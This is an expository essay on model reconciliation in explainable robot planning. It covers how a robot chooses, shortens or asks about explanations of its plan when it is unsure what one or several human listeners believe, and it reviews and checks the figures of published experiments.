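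The effect of the robot's silence depends on what she does next. If she tells a delivery driver that the gate is locked, the driver takes a detour because the robot said nothing. She may also learn more later and ask for another explanation, as a supervisor does in Chakraborti and Kambhampati's scenario after noticing a collapsed wall. They argue that deception is hard to justify when people and machines interact repeatedly, and that a person should at least consent to it beforehand.

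One remedy is to require a monotonic explanation, which no further true information can undo. At the gate, this means telling the supervisor about both the corridor and the lift, as in the conformant explanation. This takes one more message than the lucky question, but the extra message is worth sending because the explanation then doesn't rely on her mistake.

### Questions that settle more than one thing

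A single question can also settle several conditions at once. In *Model Elicitation through Direct Questioning*, Grover, Smith and Kambhampati (2020) ask about small planning tasks, which are probably easier for most people to think about than preconditions. Their example is again the robot that must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. A new teammate may know about both requirements, one of them or neither. The robot asks how she would get it from room A to room B, and her plan shows which steps she considers necessary.

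In principle, one answer could identify which of the four models is hers. In the published version, one answer isn't always enough, because tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Someone who knows both requirements and plans well would say "tuck, then move", and so would someone who knows only about the arm. The robot would need a second question to tell them apart.

Grover and colleagues also generate yes-or-no questions. For each possible precondition of an action, they look for a task that is unsolvable if the person thinks the action has that precondition and solvable if she doesn't. Every solution must include the action, because if she could reach the goal without it, the robot would learn nothing from her answer. With n possible conditions, the robot needs at most n questions, even though there are 2ⁿ models. This still assumes that her model is one of them.

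### Predicting surprise without a list of models

Sometimes there is no list, because nobody can say in advance which facts the person's model contains or what form it takes. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* approaches this case by predicting people's reactions. The agent has a stock of messages that it could give. It learns a function L that takes one step of its behavior and the messages already given, and returns 1 if the person would find the step explicable and 0 if not. It then chooses the set of messages that minimizes

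cost of the messages + α × the sum of (1 − L) over all steps

The sum is the number of steps that would still surprise the person, and α sets how many messages are worth giving to avoid a surprise.

The main example is a warehouse robot that carries boxes to a chute and sometimes detours to a station, where it recharges its battery but must also bring fragile boxes for inspection. A new employee finds the detour puzzling. She could point to that step and the robot could describe what happens there, but that would not be enough. If she thought the battery was full, she would still be confused after the robot told her that the station recharges it.

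The approach needs training data from earlier observers whose beliefs resemble the new observer's. It also assumes that the order of the messages doesn't matter and that a person judges each step from the current situation alone. In simulations with a taxi, a building with four rooms and the warehouse, the researchers altered three parameters of the robot's model to create each artificial observer. A decision tree, which classifies cases through a series of simple tests, learned the resulting labels easily.

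They then recruited 45 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker watched the warehouse robot make eight trips and marked the steps that seemed inexplicable. Before each trip after the first, the workers received a new message about the robot. The researchers excluded seven people who found nothing odd in the first trip and trained a decision tree on the labels from the other 38. The tree scored 0.935 in cross-validation, which repeatedly tests predictions on labels held back from training.

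That result is less impressive than it sounds, because only about 7% of the labels in one test set were "inexplicable", so a program that always answered "explicable" would have been right about 93% of the time. The paper also reports precision and recall of about 96%, but doesn't specify which label they refer to. The researchers gave all participants the same facts at the start so that their beliefs would be similar. The study therefore tests whether people with similar beliefs react consistently, but not what happens when their beliefs differ.

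The formal minimal explanation for the detour has two parts: this box is fragile, and fragile boxes need inspection at the station. The trained tree predicted that the second part would be enough, presumably because people worked out for themselves that the box must be fragile. A robot that assumes its listeners make no such inferences will tend to explain too much.

The objection about exploiting false beliefs is stronger here, because the agent looks for whatever removes surprise, and the researchers acknowledge that nothing in their method requires the messages to be true.

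### Working out beliefs from a conversation

Experience with earlier observers doesn't help if the robot has never met anyone like the current one. In *On Model Reconciliation*, Dung and Son (2022) let the robot start from the person's objections. The robot first proposes its plan without any explanation. The person can accept it, say why she thinks it wouldn't work, name a lower-cost plan, or point out that she already knew a correction the robot offered. If she names a lower-cost plan, the robot checks why that plan fails in its own model and offers a correction in the next round, trying the smallest candidates first.

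In Dung and Son's example, block a sits on block b, and the goal is to put b on a. The robot's plan has four actions, beginning with taking a off b. The person thinks the robot could just stack b on a. The robot tells her that it must be holding b first. She suggests picking b up and then stacking it, and the robot tells her that it can only pick up a block with nothing on top. She now agrees, but she still has a mistaken belief about what unstacking a block requires. The robot can't notice this because the belief doesn't affect this task. Dung and Son show that a different task would reveal it.

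They tested the method on twelve problems, each with six kinds of alteration to the human model. The dialogues took between one and seven rounds, but a round can contain many updates, and one three-round dialogue ended with an explanation containing 41 updates. The explanations matched those of earlier systems that knew the human model from the start. Running times ranged from two seconds to 69 minutes, and planning took most of that time in the slow cases. A second program played the human. It found an optimal plan in every round, gave exact reasons and accepted every correction, which a real supervisor might not always do.

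Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025), in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, worked with real people. Their system, Persona, starts by giving every possible model the same probability and revises the probabilities after each argument in a discussion. If the person gives an argument a probability of p, the models consistent with it share p and the rest share 1 − p. In one example, two of eight models fit the argument and p is 0.67, so the probability of each of those two rises from 0.125 to 0.335 and that of each of the other six falls to 0.055. Persona also learns how each person's stated confidence relates to probability, since people tend to overrate small probabilities and underrate large ones.

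The team recruited 200 people and kept data from 184. Each participant argued with an artificial assistant for up to five rounds about whether a fictional venue suited a company event. In every round, they rated their confidence in the assistant's argument, picked one of three counterarguments and ranked four views of the venue. Persona used the earlier rounds to predict the ranking. Its predictions for the fourth round were better after three rounds of training than after one or two (p ≤ 0.015), and it outperformed two older methods in every round.

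The benefit of the personal adjustment for confidence is less clear. Persona did slightly better than the same system without it in rounds two to four, but there was no significant difference in round five or in predicting which arguments people believed. The setting was also much easier than an open conversation, because participants chose from prepared arguments and Persona didn't have to translate their own words into logic. Tang and colleagues leave planning tasks to future work.

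Language models can do some of that translation. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, a user of a wheelchair-mounted robot arm might ask why it can't grasp the greenish cup. The question implies that the user thinks the robot can see such a cup. A language model compares the wording with the robot's lists of known objects, visible objects and available actions, and reports the first mismatch that would explain the problem. Unlike in any of the dialogue methods above, the user can also tell the robot it is wrong, for instance that the microwave is open, and the robot then changes its own model.

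The researchers tested this on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. The system correctly explained every case in which the robot hadn't located an object, and 79% of those in which an action's precondition wasn't met. Many of the errors came from odd names in the robot's database, where a kitchen cabinet was listed under its product name. With a dictionary of such names, accuracy on preconditions rose to 92%. The language model was small and ran on a local workstation, so a stronger model might do better. But the system explains why a single action is unavailable, which is easier than explaining why a whole plan is best, and the team has not yet run a user study.

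Language models can also ask the questions, but they aren't guaranteed to ask as few as possible. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), three language models received descriptions of a robot's model and a human's model, and had to ask about the human's hidden goals. Mistral asked six questions on average, Qwen four and Gemma two. A fourth language model, DeepSeek, answered them, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person would be willing to answer six questions.

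## How much longer a robust explanation is, and what partial coverage saves

A robot that doesn't ask questions can either give an explanation long enough to work for every possible model, or give a shorter one and accept some risk that it fails. The choice depends on how much longer the first explanation has to be.

### Upper and lower limits

A conformant explanation has to work in every possible model, and in each model nothing shorter than the minimally complete explanation works. A conformant explanation is therefore at least as long as the longest of these minimally complete explanations. This holds even if it includes updates that a model already contains, because those updates have no effect in that model and the rest must be enough by themselves.

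For the upper limit, suppose the robot corrects everything. It is sure of c differences between its own model and the person's, and it has labeled k other conditions as possible. Each labeled condition disagrees with the robot's model in one of its two settings, so the full list contains c + k updates. Sreedharan and colleagues give this list as the worst case, since it turns every possible model into the robot's own. Together, the limits are

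longest minimally complete explanation ≤ shortest conformant explanation ≤ c + k

On the map with the corridor, the basement door and the lift, c is 1 and k is 2. The model with an unlocked door and a working lift requires the most updates, two. The shortest conformant explanation also has two, so it reaches the lower limit. With the probabilities used earlier, a robot that knew the supervisor's model would need one update 73% of the time and two updates 27% of the time, or 1.27 on average. Not knowing her model therefore adds 0.73 of an update on average.

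The limits can also be far apart. Suppose ten shortcuts are closed and the supervisor thinks exactly one of them is open, but the robot doesn't know which. A single update is enough in each of the ten possible models, so the lower limit is 1. The robot still has to name all ten, because any one it leaves out might be the one she thinks is open.

### Why the separate explanations don't add up

Computing the shortest explanation for each model and giving the person all of them together doesn't always work. Suppose the robot that must tuck in its arm and crouch before moving has a new teammate who thinks that moving has no requirements. The robot isn't sure whether she knows that tucking the arm also lowers the body.

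If she doesn't know this, the shortest explanation is "moving requires a tucked arm". If she does, "moving requires crouching" works equally well. She could imagine the robot crouching without tucking its arm, but that would take just as many steps, so the robot's plan still looks optimal.

Suppose the separate searches return one of these updates for each model, and the robot gives her both. If she doesn't know that tucking lowers the body, she now believes that the robot has to crouch, and the plan looks invalid to her because it includes no crouching. The update about the arm would have been enough on its own, whether or not she knows that tucking lowers the body. The combined explanation is twice as long as the best conformant one, and it fails in a model where the arm update alone would have succeeded. This is why the upper limit is the complete list of differences and not the combined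 list of separate explanations.

### Leaving some possibilities uncovered

Now suppose there are three shortcuts to the laboratory, all closed, and the supervisor believes each one is open with probability p, independently of the others. Covering every possibility takes three updates. If the robot names only j of the shortcuts, its explanation works when she already knows that the others are closed, so its robustness is

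R = (1 − p)^(3 − j)

| Shortcuts named | Robustness at p = 1/2 | Robustness at p = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

At p = 1/2 every update doubles the robustness, so the first adds only one eighth and the last adds one half. A single open shortcut in her model is enough to make the robot's route look wasteful, so most of the benefit comes from ruling out the last one. A robot that stops when the next update would add little robustness might therefore not give any updates.

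At p = 1/10 the robot can save more, because it is already right 73% of the time without any explanation. But the savings don't grow with the size of the problem. Suppose p is 0.05 and the required robustness is at least 0.9. The robot can leave out two shortcuts, since 0.95² is just over 0.9, but not three. That shortens a list of three updates to one, but a list of thirty only to twenty-eight.

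Partial coverage is more useful when the probabilities differ. For example, the robot might estimate that the supervisor has a 0.9 chance of believing the first shortcut is open, 0.5 for the second and 0.01 for the third. Naming the first two then gives a robustness of 0.99, but this depends on the robot's estimate of 0.01 being accurate.

Sreedharan and colleagues' definition of robustness allows such compromises, and they mention explanations that work in as many models as possible. But their algorithms accept only a robustness of 1, and their experiments don't measure what a lower target would save.

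The robot could instead ask about each shortcut and correct only the mistakes. At p = 1/2, this takes three questions and an average of 1.5 updates, which halves the explanation but lengthens the exchange from 3 messages to 4.5.

The robot can also wait for objections, as in Dung and Son's dialogues. Each false belief then requires one objection and one correction, which makes 6p messages on average. That is 3 messages at p = 1/2, the same as the full list, and 0.6 at p = 1/10. Waiting therefore takes fewer messages than the full list whenever p is below 1/2, but a supervisor who silently concludes that the robot is faulty never hears the correction.

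### Explanation lengths in the 2018 experiment

Sreedharan and colleagues compared the lengths of their three kinds of explanation on fifteen problems, five each from Blocksworld, Logistics and Rover. For each problem, they created the human model by removing five random facts from the robot's model. They then marked random conditions as possible, so that the robot was unsure of some of the person's beliefs. The table below sums the results they list for individual problems; the totals don't appear in their paper.

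| Domain | Conformant: updates (about uncertain facts) | Conditional: updates + questions | First anytime solution: updates + questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 18 (8) | 16 + 8 | 13 + 12 |
| Logistics | 24 (13) | 23 + 13 | 12 + 17 |
| Rover | 14 (4) | 10 + 4 | 16 + 11 |
| All fifteen problems | 56 (25) | 49 + 25 | 41 + 40 |

The conformant explanations had 3.7 updates on average. Almost half of these updates concerned uncertain facts, so they may have been unnecessary. In two Blocksworld problems, the robot gave six updates to a person who was missing only five facts, so she already believed at least one of them.

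Asking questions removed surprisingly few updates: the conditional explanations contained 25 questions but only seven fewer updates than the conformant ones. In thirteen of the fifteen problems, the number of questions equaled the number of updates about uncertain facts in the conformant explanation. The search seems to have done little more than turn each of those updates into a question, and the person usually needed the correction anyway. About one in four questions made an update unnecessary in the experiment, compared with half in the example of the three shortcuts at p = 1/2.

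Even that rate may overstate the savings, because two of the seven saved updates come from results that seem to conflict with the definitions. In Rover problems 1 and 5, the conditional explanation has one update and no questions, while the conformant explanation has two updates. But a conditional explanation without questions is a fixed set of updates that works in every possible model, so it is also a conformant explanation. The conformant search returns a shortest explanation, so it should have found this one. Either the table contains an error or the two programs solved slightly different problems. Without these two Rover problems, 25 questions saved five updates.

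The figures for the anytime method also fit poorly with Sreedharan and colleagues' statement that it produces longer explanations. In their table, its first solutions have 41 updates in total, the fewest of the three methods, and are longer than the conformant explanations in only four problems. The statement would make sense if they were comparing these 41 updates with the 31 conformant updates about known differences, or if they were counting questions too, since the anytime method needs 81 messages in all. Its explanations can be short because each assumption the person confirms counts as a question and may make an update unnecessary.

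### When beliefs come in degrees

In all these calculations the supervisor either believes a shortcut is open or doesn't. The weighted logical formulas of Vasileiou and colleagues instead give every possible situation ω a probability:

P(ω) = exp(total weight of the formulas that hold in ω) / Z

where Z makes all the probabilities add up to 1. A weight of 3 on "corridor A is crowded", with no other formulas about it, means a probability of 95%, and a weight of 0.5 means 62%.

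To measure how far an explanation E raises the probability of a conclusion φ, such as "taking corridor B was right", Vasileiou and colleagues use its explanatory gain, which they take from the statistician I. J. Good:

G(E, φ) = log₂( P(φ given E) / P(φ) )

A gain of 1 means that the explanation doubles the probability of the conclusion φ. The gain is highest when E logically implies φ, because φ then has probability 1.

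In their 2025 journal article, Vasileiou and colleagues apply this to a delivery robot that avoids the shorter corridor A. Stating only that the corridor is very likely crowded raises the probability of the conclusion from about 0.58 to 0.62, a gain of 0.1 on a base-2 log scale. Adding two statements about what can happen when the robot moves through a crowded corridor raises the probability to 1, a total gain of 0.79, so an explanation three times as long gains almost eight times as much.

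They choose between explanations by explanatory power, which is an explanation's gain plus γ times the probability of the explanation itself, where γ lies between 0 and 1. The three-statement explanation has the higher explanatory power, 1.04 to 0.5. Length matters only indirectly, because adding a statement can never make an explanation more probable. Even at γ = 1, this penalty can't outweigh a doubling in the probability of the conclusion.

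The three shortcuts show how gain differs from robustness. At p = 1/2, the probability that all three are closed is 1/8, and each shortcut the robot names doubles it. Each update therefore adds 1 to the gain, but the amount it adds to robustness grows from 1/8 for the first update to 1/2 for the third. If the robot subtracted a fixed penalty from the gain for each update, it would name either all three shortcuts or none. With unequal probabilities, it would name only the shortcuts she is most likely to believe are open, which at a penalty of 0.5 means those with a probability above 0.29.

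### Whose uncertainty it is

The probability of the conclusion given the explanation equals the robustness here because the three beliefs are independent, but the two can differ when beliefs are connected. Suppose the supervisor is equally likely to think that all three shortcuts are open or that all three are closed, and the robot tells her that the first one is closed. If she thought they were all open, she still thinks the other two are, so the robustness of this explanation is one half. But conditioning on "the first shortcut is closed" rules out the case where she thought all three were open, which raises the probability of the conclusion to 1.

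Each result is correct for a different listener. If the supervisor is unsure whether the whole building is open or closed, she can infer the state of the other shortcuts from hearing about one, and she will accept the route. If she has a firm opinion and only the robot is unsure what it is, hearing about one shortcut does not change her mind about the rest.

Vasileiou and colleagues argue that people hold beliefs with different degrees of certainty, but they also describe the distribution as the agent's uncertainty about the human model. A system that used conditioning for the agent's uncertainty could be far too confident in a short explanation. Persona, the dialogue system of Tang and colleagues, avoids some of the confusion between the two kinds of uncertainty because its probabilities apply to whole human models.

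### Adding beliefs and withdrawing them

When a person's existing beliefs conflict with an explanation, Vasileiou and colleagues divide the explanation into statements to add, E⁺, and beliefs to withdraw, E⁻. The gain then has two parts:

G = log₂( P(φ given E⁺) / P(φ) ) + log₂( P(E⁺ given that E⁻ is false) / P(E⁺) )

The first part measures how much the added statements support the conclusion. The second measures how much easier it is to accept those statements after giving up the conflicting beliefs.

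In the delivery example, the supervisor doubts that corridor A is crowded. The robot tells her that the corridor is crowded, that she is wrong to think otherwise, and that the robot would probably get stuck there. This raises the probability of the conclusion from 0.4 to 0.7 and the probability of the added statements from 0.15 to 1. The article gives a total gain of 3.04, but these probabilities yield about 3.54.

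Roughly three quarters of that gain comes from the second part, so the score is high mainly because the robot has removed a strong objection to its own statements. The supervisor still thinks there is a 30% chance that the robot chose wrongly. The explanation would therefore be unfinished under model reconciliation, which requires the plan to look optimal. The measure does work sensibly for superfluous statements, since adding something she is already certain of changes neither part.

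### Trading length for probability

Vasileiou and colleagues compute such explanations by starting from a method for finding the smallest set of statements that implies a conclusion. This method proposes a candidate set and checks whether the conclusion could still be false. If so, it finds a group of statements such that every valid explanation must contain at least one of them. The next candidate is the smallest set with a member from every group found so far.

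With the three shortcuts, each failed check reveals one more shortcut the robot has to mention, so the program finishes after four checks. Trying all smaller sets of updates first would take eight. With twenty shortcuts, the program would need 21 checks instead of more than a million. In less simple problems, however, finding the smallest set that covers all the groups can be hard.

The probabilistic version first narrows down the statements that the explanation may use:

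1. Give the agent's statements such large weights that they outweigh everything in the human model.
2. Find the k most probable situations in which the conclusion is true.
3. Keep only those of the agent's statements that hold in all k situations.
4. If these statements, together with what the agent and the person already share, imply the conclusion, search among them for a smallest explanation. Otherwise, reduce k by one and return to step 3.

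A larger k raises the minimum probability of an explanation but may also make the explanation longer. When the method explains a conclusion from a single weighted model, every statement it keeps is true in all k situations, so the explanation is at least as probable as those situations combined. In one example, the two most probable situations have probabilities of 0.57 and 0.20, so the explanation's probability is at least 0.77. However, a larger k leaves fewer statements to choose from, which can rule out the shortest explanation.

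In their 2024 experiments, Vasileiou and colleagues used planning problems, scheduling problems and random logical formulas, with a limit of 500 seconds for each. They created human models at five levels of difference from the agent's model. At the lowest level, they removed 10% of the agent's formulas and shortened another 10%; at the highest, they removed 50% and shortened another 50%. They compared the probabilistic method at k = 200 with the basic method, which ignores the weights.

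The probabilistic method solved 28 planning problems at the mildest grade and 24 at the most severe, while the basic method solved 25 and 22. Both methods solved the same number of scheduling problems, but the probabilistic one took about a third less time. It did worse on the random formulas, solving 20 or 21 problems at each grade while the basic method solved between 23 and 29, because finding the most probable situations took too long. With both methods, explanations generally grew longer as the models differed more.

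These results show that the computation is feasible for many problems of this size. We can't tell from them whether the probabilities led to better explanations, because the researchers assigned the weights at random, did not report the explanatory gain in these tests, and had no human participants.

### Does the number of updates measure effort?

All these comparisons of length treat every update as equally demanding. Sreedharan and colleagues define an update as a single change to the formal model, so the count depends partly on how somebody wrote that model. In their example, the robot explains that moving from location 1 to location 2 requires a tucked arm. A building with ten locations has ninety such moves, so correcting them all would count as ninety updates, even though a person would just say that the robot has to tuck in its arm before moving anywhere.

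In a footnote to their 2018 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues concede that other measures might capture mental effort better. They expect that changing the measure would leave their methods largely the same, because it mainly affects when the search stops. Their expectation is plausible if an extra update never makes an explanation easier to follow. But suppose a flood has closed all three shortcuts. Mentioning the flood adds an update, yet it might make the other three easier to understand and remember. A search that always tries the least demanding set first could then stop at the bare list and never reach the version with the flood.

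Questions are even harder to compare with updates. If answering a question takes w times as much effort as hearing an update, the conditional explanations in the 2018 experiment took as much effort as 49 + 25w updates, compared with 56 for the conformant ones. Asking therefore saved effort only if w was below 0.28, or below 0.375 for the first anytime solutions. A quick yes or no might be that easy for the supervisor at her desk, but probably not for a rescue commander who has to check a map before answering.

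Superfluous updates may also take less effort than new ones. If a familiar update takes half as much effort, the effort of hearing the full list of three shortcuts falls from 3 to 2.25 at p = 1/2, and asking first is worthwhile only if w is below one quarter. But if repetition irritates the listener, as Sreedharan and colleagues fear, a familiar update could be more of a burden than a new one, and asking would be worthwhile at a higher w.

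One way to allow for such differences is to give each update its own cost. Tang, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Model Reconciliation via Cost-Optimal Explanations in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, look for the set of updates that reconciles the probabilities in the agent's and the person's models at the lowest total cost. Additive costs can give a difficult correction more weight than an easy one, but they can't represent how the flood update makes the others easier to understand.

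## Explaining one plan to several people at once

The effort an update takes also depends on who hears it, since one person may already know what is news to another. For example, the supervisor expects the robot to use the corridor, while the caretaker expects it to use the basement.

Sreedharan and colleagues merge the two human models into one annotated model to find a single explanation for both listeners. They mark a condition as certain if it appears in every listener's model and as possible if it appears in only some. The same rule applies to initial facts, preconditions, effects and goals.

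In the merged model, "the lift works" is certain because both listeners believe it, while "the corridor is clear" and "the basement door is unlocked" are possible because only one listener believes each. The robot then runs the conformant search. In M_max, the most permissive combination, both the corridor and the basement are usable, so the robot has to say that the corridor is blocked and the lift is out of order. Each listener needs one of the two updates, so no shorter explanation would satisfy both.

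### A commander and a teammate who expect different routes

Sreedharan and colleagues demonstrate the method with a variation on their rescue scenario. The robot again has to go from P1 to P5 while the commander follows from outside. This time, the robot first needs tools from a human teammate, who is inside the building at P10. It plans to meet the teammate at P4, on the way.

The commander wrongly believes the path from P1 to P9 is clear and the path from P2 to P3 is closed. She expects the robot to go through P9 to P10, collect the tools there and continue to P5 through P4. The teammate makes the same two mistakes and also thinks the path from P4 to P5 is blocked. He expects to hand over the tools at P9, after which the robot would take a longer route through P6, P7 and P8.

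The search returns three updates:

| Update | Commander | Teammate |
|---|---|---|
| The path from P4 to P5 is clear | Already believes it | Needs it to see that the robot can reach P5 through P4 |
| The path from P1 to P9 is not clear | Needs it to see why they don't meet at P9 or P10 | Needs it for the same reason |
| The path from P2 to P3 is clear | Needs it to see why they can meet at P4 | Needs it for the same reason |

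This is an easy case for merging because the teammate makes all of the commander's mistakes and one more, so a list of the teammate's mistakes is an explanation that satisfies both of them. A harder test would involve two people who each know something the other doesn't.

The example also shows how merging adds models. The commander and the teammate disagree about only one path, but "clear" and "collapsed" are separate facts, so merging their two models produces one that represents four.

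### Combinations that nobody believes

The extra models can make an explanation longer than necessary. Suppose a guard and a technician both know that the corridor and the basement are unusable. The only other shortcut would take five minutes and crosses a yard and then a workshop, both of which are closed. The guard thinks only the workshop is closed, while the technician thinks only the yard is. Neither sees a usable shortcut, so both already think the ten-minute atrium route is best, and the robot has nothing to explain.

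In the merged model, however, the yard and the workshop are both possibly open. M_max contains a five-minute route that neither person thinks exists, so the atrium route fails the test. The search therefore returns an unnecessary update, such as "the yard is closed", and would return ten unnecessary updates if there were ten such shortcuts.

M_min can cause the same problem. Suppose the robot's plan includes driving up to a door and then scanning a parcel. One person thinks driving up opens the door, and another thinks scanning the parcel does. The plan looks valid to both, but in M_min neither action opens the door, so the robot has to explain how the door works.

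For a fixed list of people, an explanation that passes the two-model test will satisfy everyone, but one that fails might satisfy them too. The problem grows with the number of disagreements. If three people disagree about ten conditions, the merged model represents 1,024 models, and those people hold at most three of them.

The robot can avoid these extra updates by checking each candidate explanation against each person's own model. For n people, this means finding up to n optimal plans per candidate, while the merged test needs only one. The extra computation is manageable for two or three colleagues. If the robot is also unsure what each person believes, it can build a separate M_max and M_min for each of them.

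An explanation that passes the stricter merged test still works after people pick up beliefs from one another, provided that they all continue to accept the robot's updates. Suppose the robot says nothing, and the guard mentions to the technician that the yard is open. The technician already thought the workshop was open, so now she sees a five-minute shortcut and wonders why the robot isn't using it. Nobody held both beliefs before the conversation, but the merged model included that combination, as it does every combination people can reach by adopting each other's beliefs. Even a monotonic explanation could fail here, because it is only guaranteed to hold when people learn more true information, and the guard's belief is false.

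So the merged test suits a team, and the individual check suits listeners who won't discuss the task with each other, such as visitors who pass the robot at different times.

### One public message or several private ones

The robot could also explain its plan to each person separately. Sreedharan and colleagues leave this choice to the designer and say it depends on the domain and how the people work together. The choice depends largely on whether the robot's time or the listeners' time matters more.

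| Listeners | Public: updates given | Public: updates heard, all listeners | Private: updates given and heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor and caretaker | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Commander and teammate | 3 | 6 | At most 5 |
| Ten people who only need to hear about the corridor | 1 | 10 | 10 |

A public message can save the robot a lot of repetition when people share mistakes. But no listener hears less than they would in a private explanation, because the message has to be at least as long as the longest explanation any one of them needs. The supervisor hears about a lift she would never have thought of using, and the caretaker hears about rubble he already knew about.

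Sreedharan and colleagues concede that a larger audience needs a much longer explanation, and they suggest that a robot might sometimes satisfy only some of its listeners. The robot could also combine the two approaches. In the rescue example, it could announce the two updates both people need and tell only the teammate about the path from P4 to P5. The robot would still give three updates, but the listeners would hear five in total instead of six.

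Some evidence suggests that people notice the extra length. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) concerns decisions that software agents reach jointly, such as a schedule. The researchers split 130 people into two equal groups. One group compared explanations of length two and three, and the other compared lengths two and four. Participants strongly preferred the shorter explanation, especially when the difference was larger. They were asked which explanation was easier to understand and which they would rather pass on to others, so the study doesn't show whether the longer explanations left anyone worse informed.

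A public message can also reveal who was mistaken. The caretaker, for example, might prefer not to learn about the broken lift in front of his supervisor. Group recommender systems, which suggest a film or a restaurant for several people at once, have a similar problem. *Explaining Group Recommendations via Counterfactuals* (2026) explains a suggestion by finding past choices without which the system would not have made it. If those choices all belong to one member, that person may feel the system is biased against them. *Designing Explanations for Group Recommender Systems* (2021) lists privacy and fairness among the open problems and mentions work on tactful explanations that avoid damaging friendships.

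Neither approach is clearly faster. The merged search was faster than separate searches for sixteen models but not for two, and most teams are closer in size to two. The merged search can also be much slower when people make different mistakes. If two people each have ten false beliefs and none in common, two separate searches have at most 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 sets of updates to consider, while a merged search has up to 2²⁰, or over a million.

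### The argument from shared mental models

Sreedharan and colleagues argue for a public message mainly because they think inconsistent private explanations are especially harmful in human teams, which rely on shared mental models (a common understanding of the task).

The private explanations can't contradict each other outright, since every update has to agree with the robot's own planning model. But they can stop working once people share what they were told, as when the caretaker tells the supervisor about the basement door. With the public message, she already knows about the lift, so hearing about the door doesn't change which route she expects.

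But a public message doesn't necessarily give people a shared model. After hearing about the corridor and the lift, the supervisor still thinks the basement door is locked and the caretaker still knows that it isn't. They agree about the best route, but their different beliefs about the door will matter if they later have to evacuate through the basement.

Nobody has tested the argument directly. The user studies by Sreedharan and colleagues didn't include explanations for several people.

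The premise has indirect support. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) cites human-factors research in which teams with more closely aligned mental models tended to perform better. This is a correlation, and it may arise simply because good teams talk more.

*Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests an AI coach that first learns from practice sessions how team members behave when they have different intentions. During the task, the coach infers what each member is trying to do. When their intentions seem to conflict, it prompts them to pause and reconsider, and offers a suggestion. In a randomized trial with two-member teams and two simulated tasks, moving objects and responding to a flood, the coach significantly improved performance with few interruptions. Participants found it helpful and trustworthy.

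This suggests that detecting and correcting misunderstandings during a task can help a team. But the coach aligned people's intentions rather than their beliefs about a robot's planning model, and the trial didn't compare a common message with separate ones.

### Explaining decisions that affect a group

Few later experiments give people with different knowledge the same explanation together. More often, one person judges a decision made for a group. Waterschoot, Tintarev and colleagues (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, showed 271 participants restaurant ratings from fictitious groups of five, in which four members had similar tastes and one didn't. The system chose a restaurant by the highest total rating, by the number of ratings above three, or by avoiding whatever any member strongly disliked. Participants saw no explanation, a sentence about the rule, or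 that sentence with a bar chart. They then had to predict recommendations, work out what would change them and spot errors.

Neither type of explanation improved the participants' performance or their sense of understanding, but the decision rule affected both. Choosing a rule that people can follow may therefore help more than adding detail to the explanation. However, the participants weren't members of the groups, so the study couldn't show how real members would react to an explanation that favored someone else.

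*'Why didn't you allocate this task to them?'* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) comes closer to addressing differing beliefs. It describes a system that divides tasks among team members, each of whom knows their own costs but has only a rough idea of everyone else's. The system uses the true costs to simulate a negotiation and proposes a division that everybody should accept. A member who thinks another division would be better can propose it as a foil. The system then shows, step by step, how the others would respond, until the negotiation reaches a result that is no better for that member than the original proposal.

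This is a private explanation of a shared decision. It answers one person's objection and reveals other people's costs only as needed to refute it.

Zahedi and colleagues tested the system on 38 students with two scenarios, one about cooking a meal and one about a class project. Most participants considered the proposed division fair. Those who didn't rated three explanations from 1 to 5:

| Explanation | Convincing: cooking, 3 tasks | Convincing: class project, 5 tasks |
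|---|---|---|
| A bare statement that the others would refuse | 2.33 | 2.8 |
| All costs for every possible division | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| The simulated negotiation | 4.0 | 4.4 |

The full list was as convincing as the negotiation with three tasks, but less convincing with five. In the class project, the negotiation was the hardest of the three explanations to understand, scoring 3.8 against 4.2 for the full list. Only participants who objected gave ratings, and they were fewer than half of the total. In a second study, 40 graduate students divided the work on a research paper, and those who objected saw only the negotiation. On average, they found it understandable and moderately convincing.

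In simulations with two people and five projects, explanations grew longer the more people underestimated each other's costs. Someone who makes this error tends to think their colleague should do more. A person who overestimates those costs has less reason to object and may need no explanation. The longest explanation had eight of a possible 31 steps.

### Teaching a mixed group by demonstration

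A robot can also show people how it makes decisions instead of telling them. With model updates, sending the full list of differences always works for everyone. Lopes and Melo (2019), in *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, prove that demonstrations offer no such guarantee for learners who watch what a teacher does and infer which outcomes the teacher values.

In their example, one outcome is worth twice as much as another but takes an extra step to reach. The first step towards it always succeeds for learner A and usually fails for learner B. Given the same values, A should therefore choose the better outcome and B the easier one. If the teacher demonstrates the best choice for one learner, the other infers the wrong values. Leaving this choice out of the demonstration doesn't help, because the learners then have too little information. A statement such as "this outcome is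 worth twice as much" would mean the same to both, but each learner interprets a demonstration using the model they already have.

When the learners are similar enough, teaching them together can save time. *Understanding Robot Minds* (Jayaraman, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) simulated 300 teams of three who had to learn how a delivery robot weighs crossing rubble against recharging and taking extra steps. Each round consisted of demonstrations, a test and feedback. The robot chose its demonstrations to suit the weakest learner, the strongest learner, the beliefs all members shared, or the beliefs held by at least one member. For comparison, it also taught members one at a time.

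Group teaching took 7.67 rounds on average and individual teaching took 17.13. The teams ended with similar knowledge, 0.64 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. As with public messages, group teaching was better for the teacher's time than for the learners'. Each learner sat through about two more rounds than in individual teaching, which averaged about 5.7 rounds per learner.

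The four ways of choosing group demonstrations didn't differ significantly overall, but the best choice depended on the team. Demonstrations based on the whole team's beliefs worked better for teams of fast learners, and those aimed at individuals worked better for teams of slow learners. When the members' answers conflicted so much that they had no belief in common, the robot used the majority's answers and ignored the rest, which conformant explanation does not allow.

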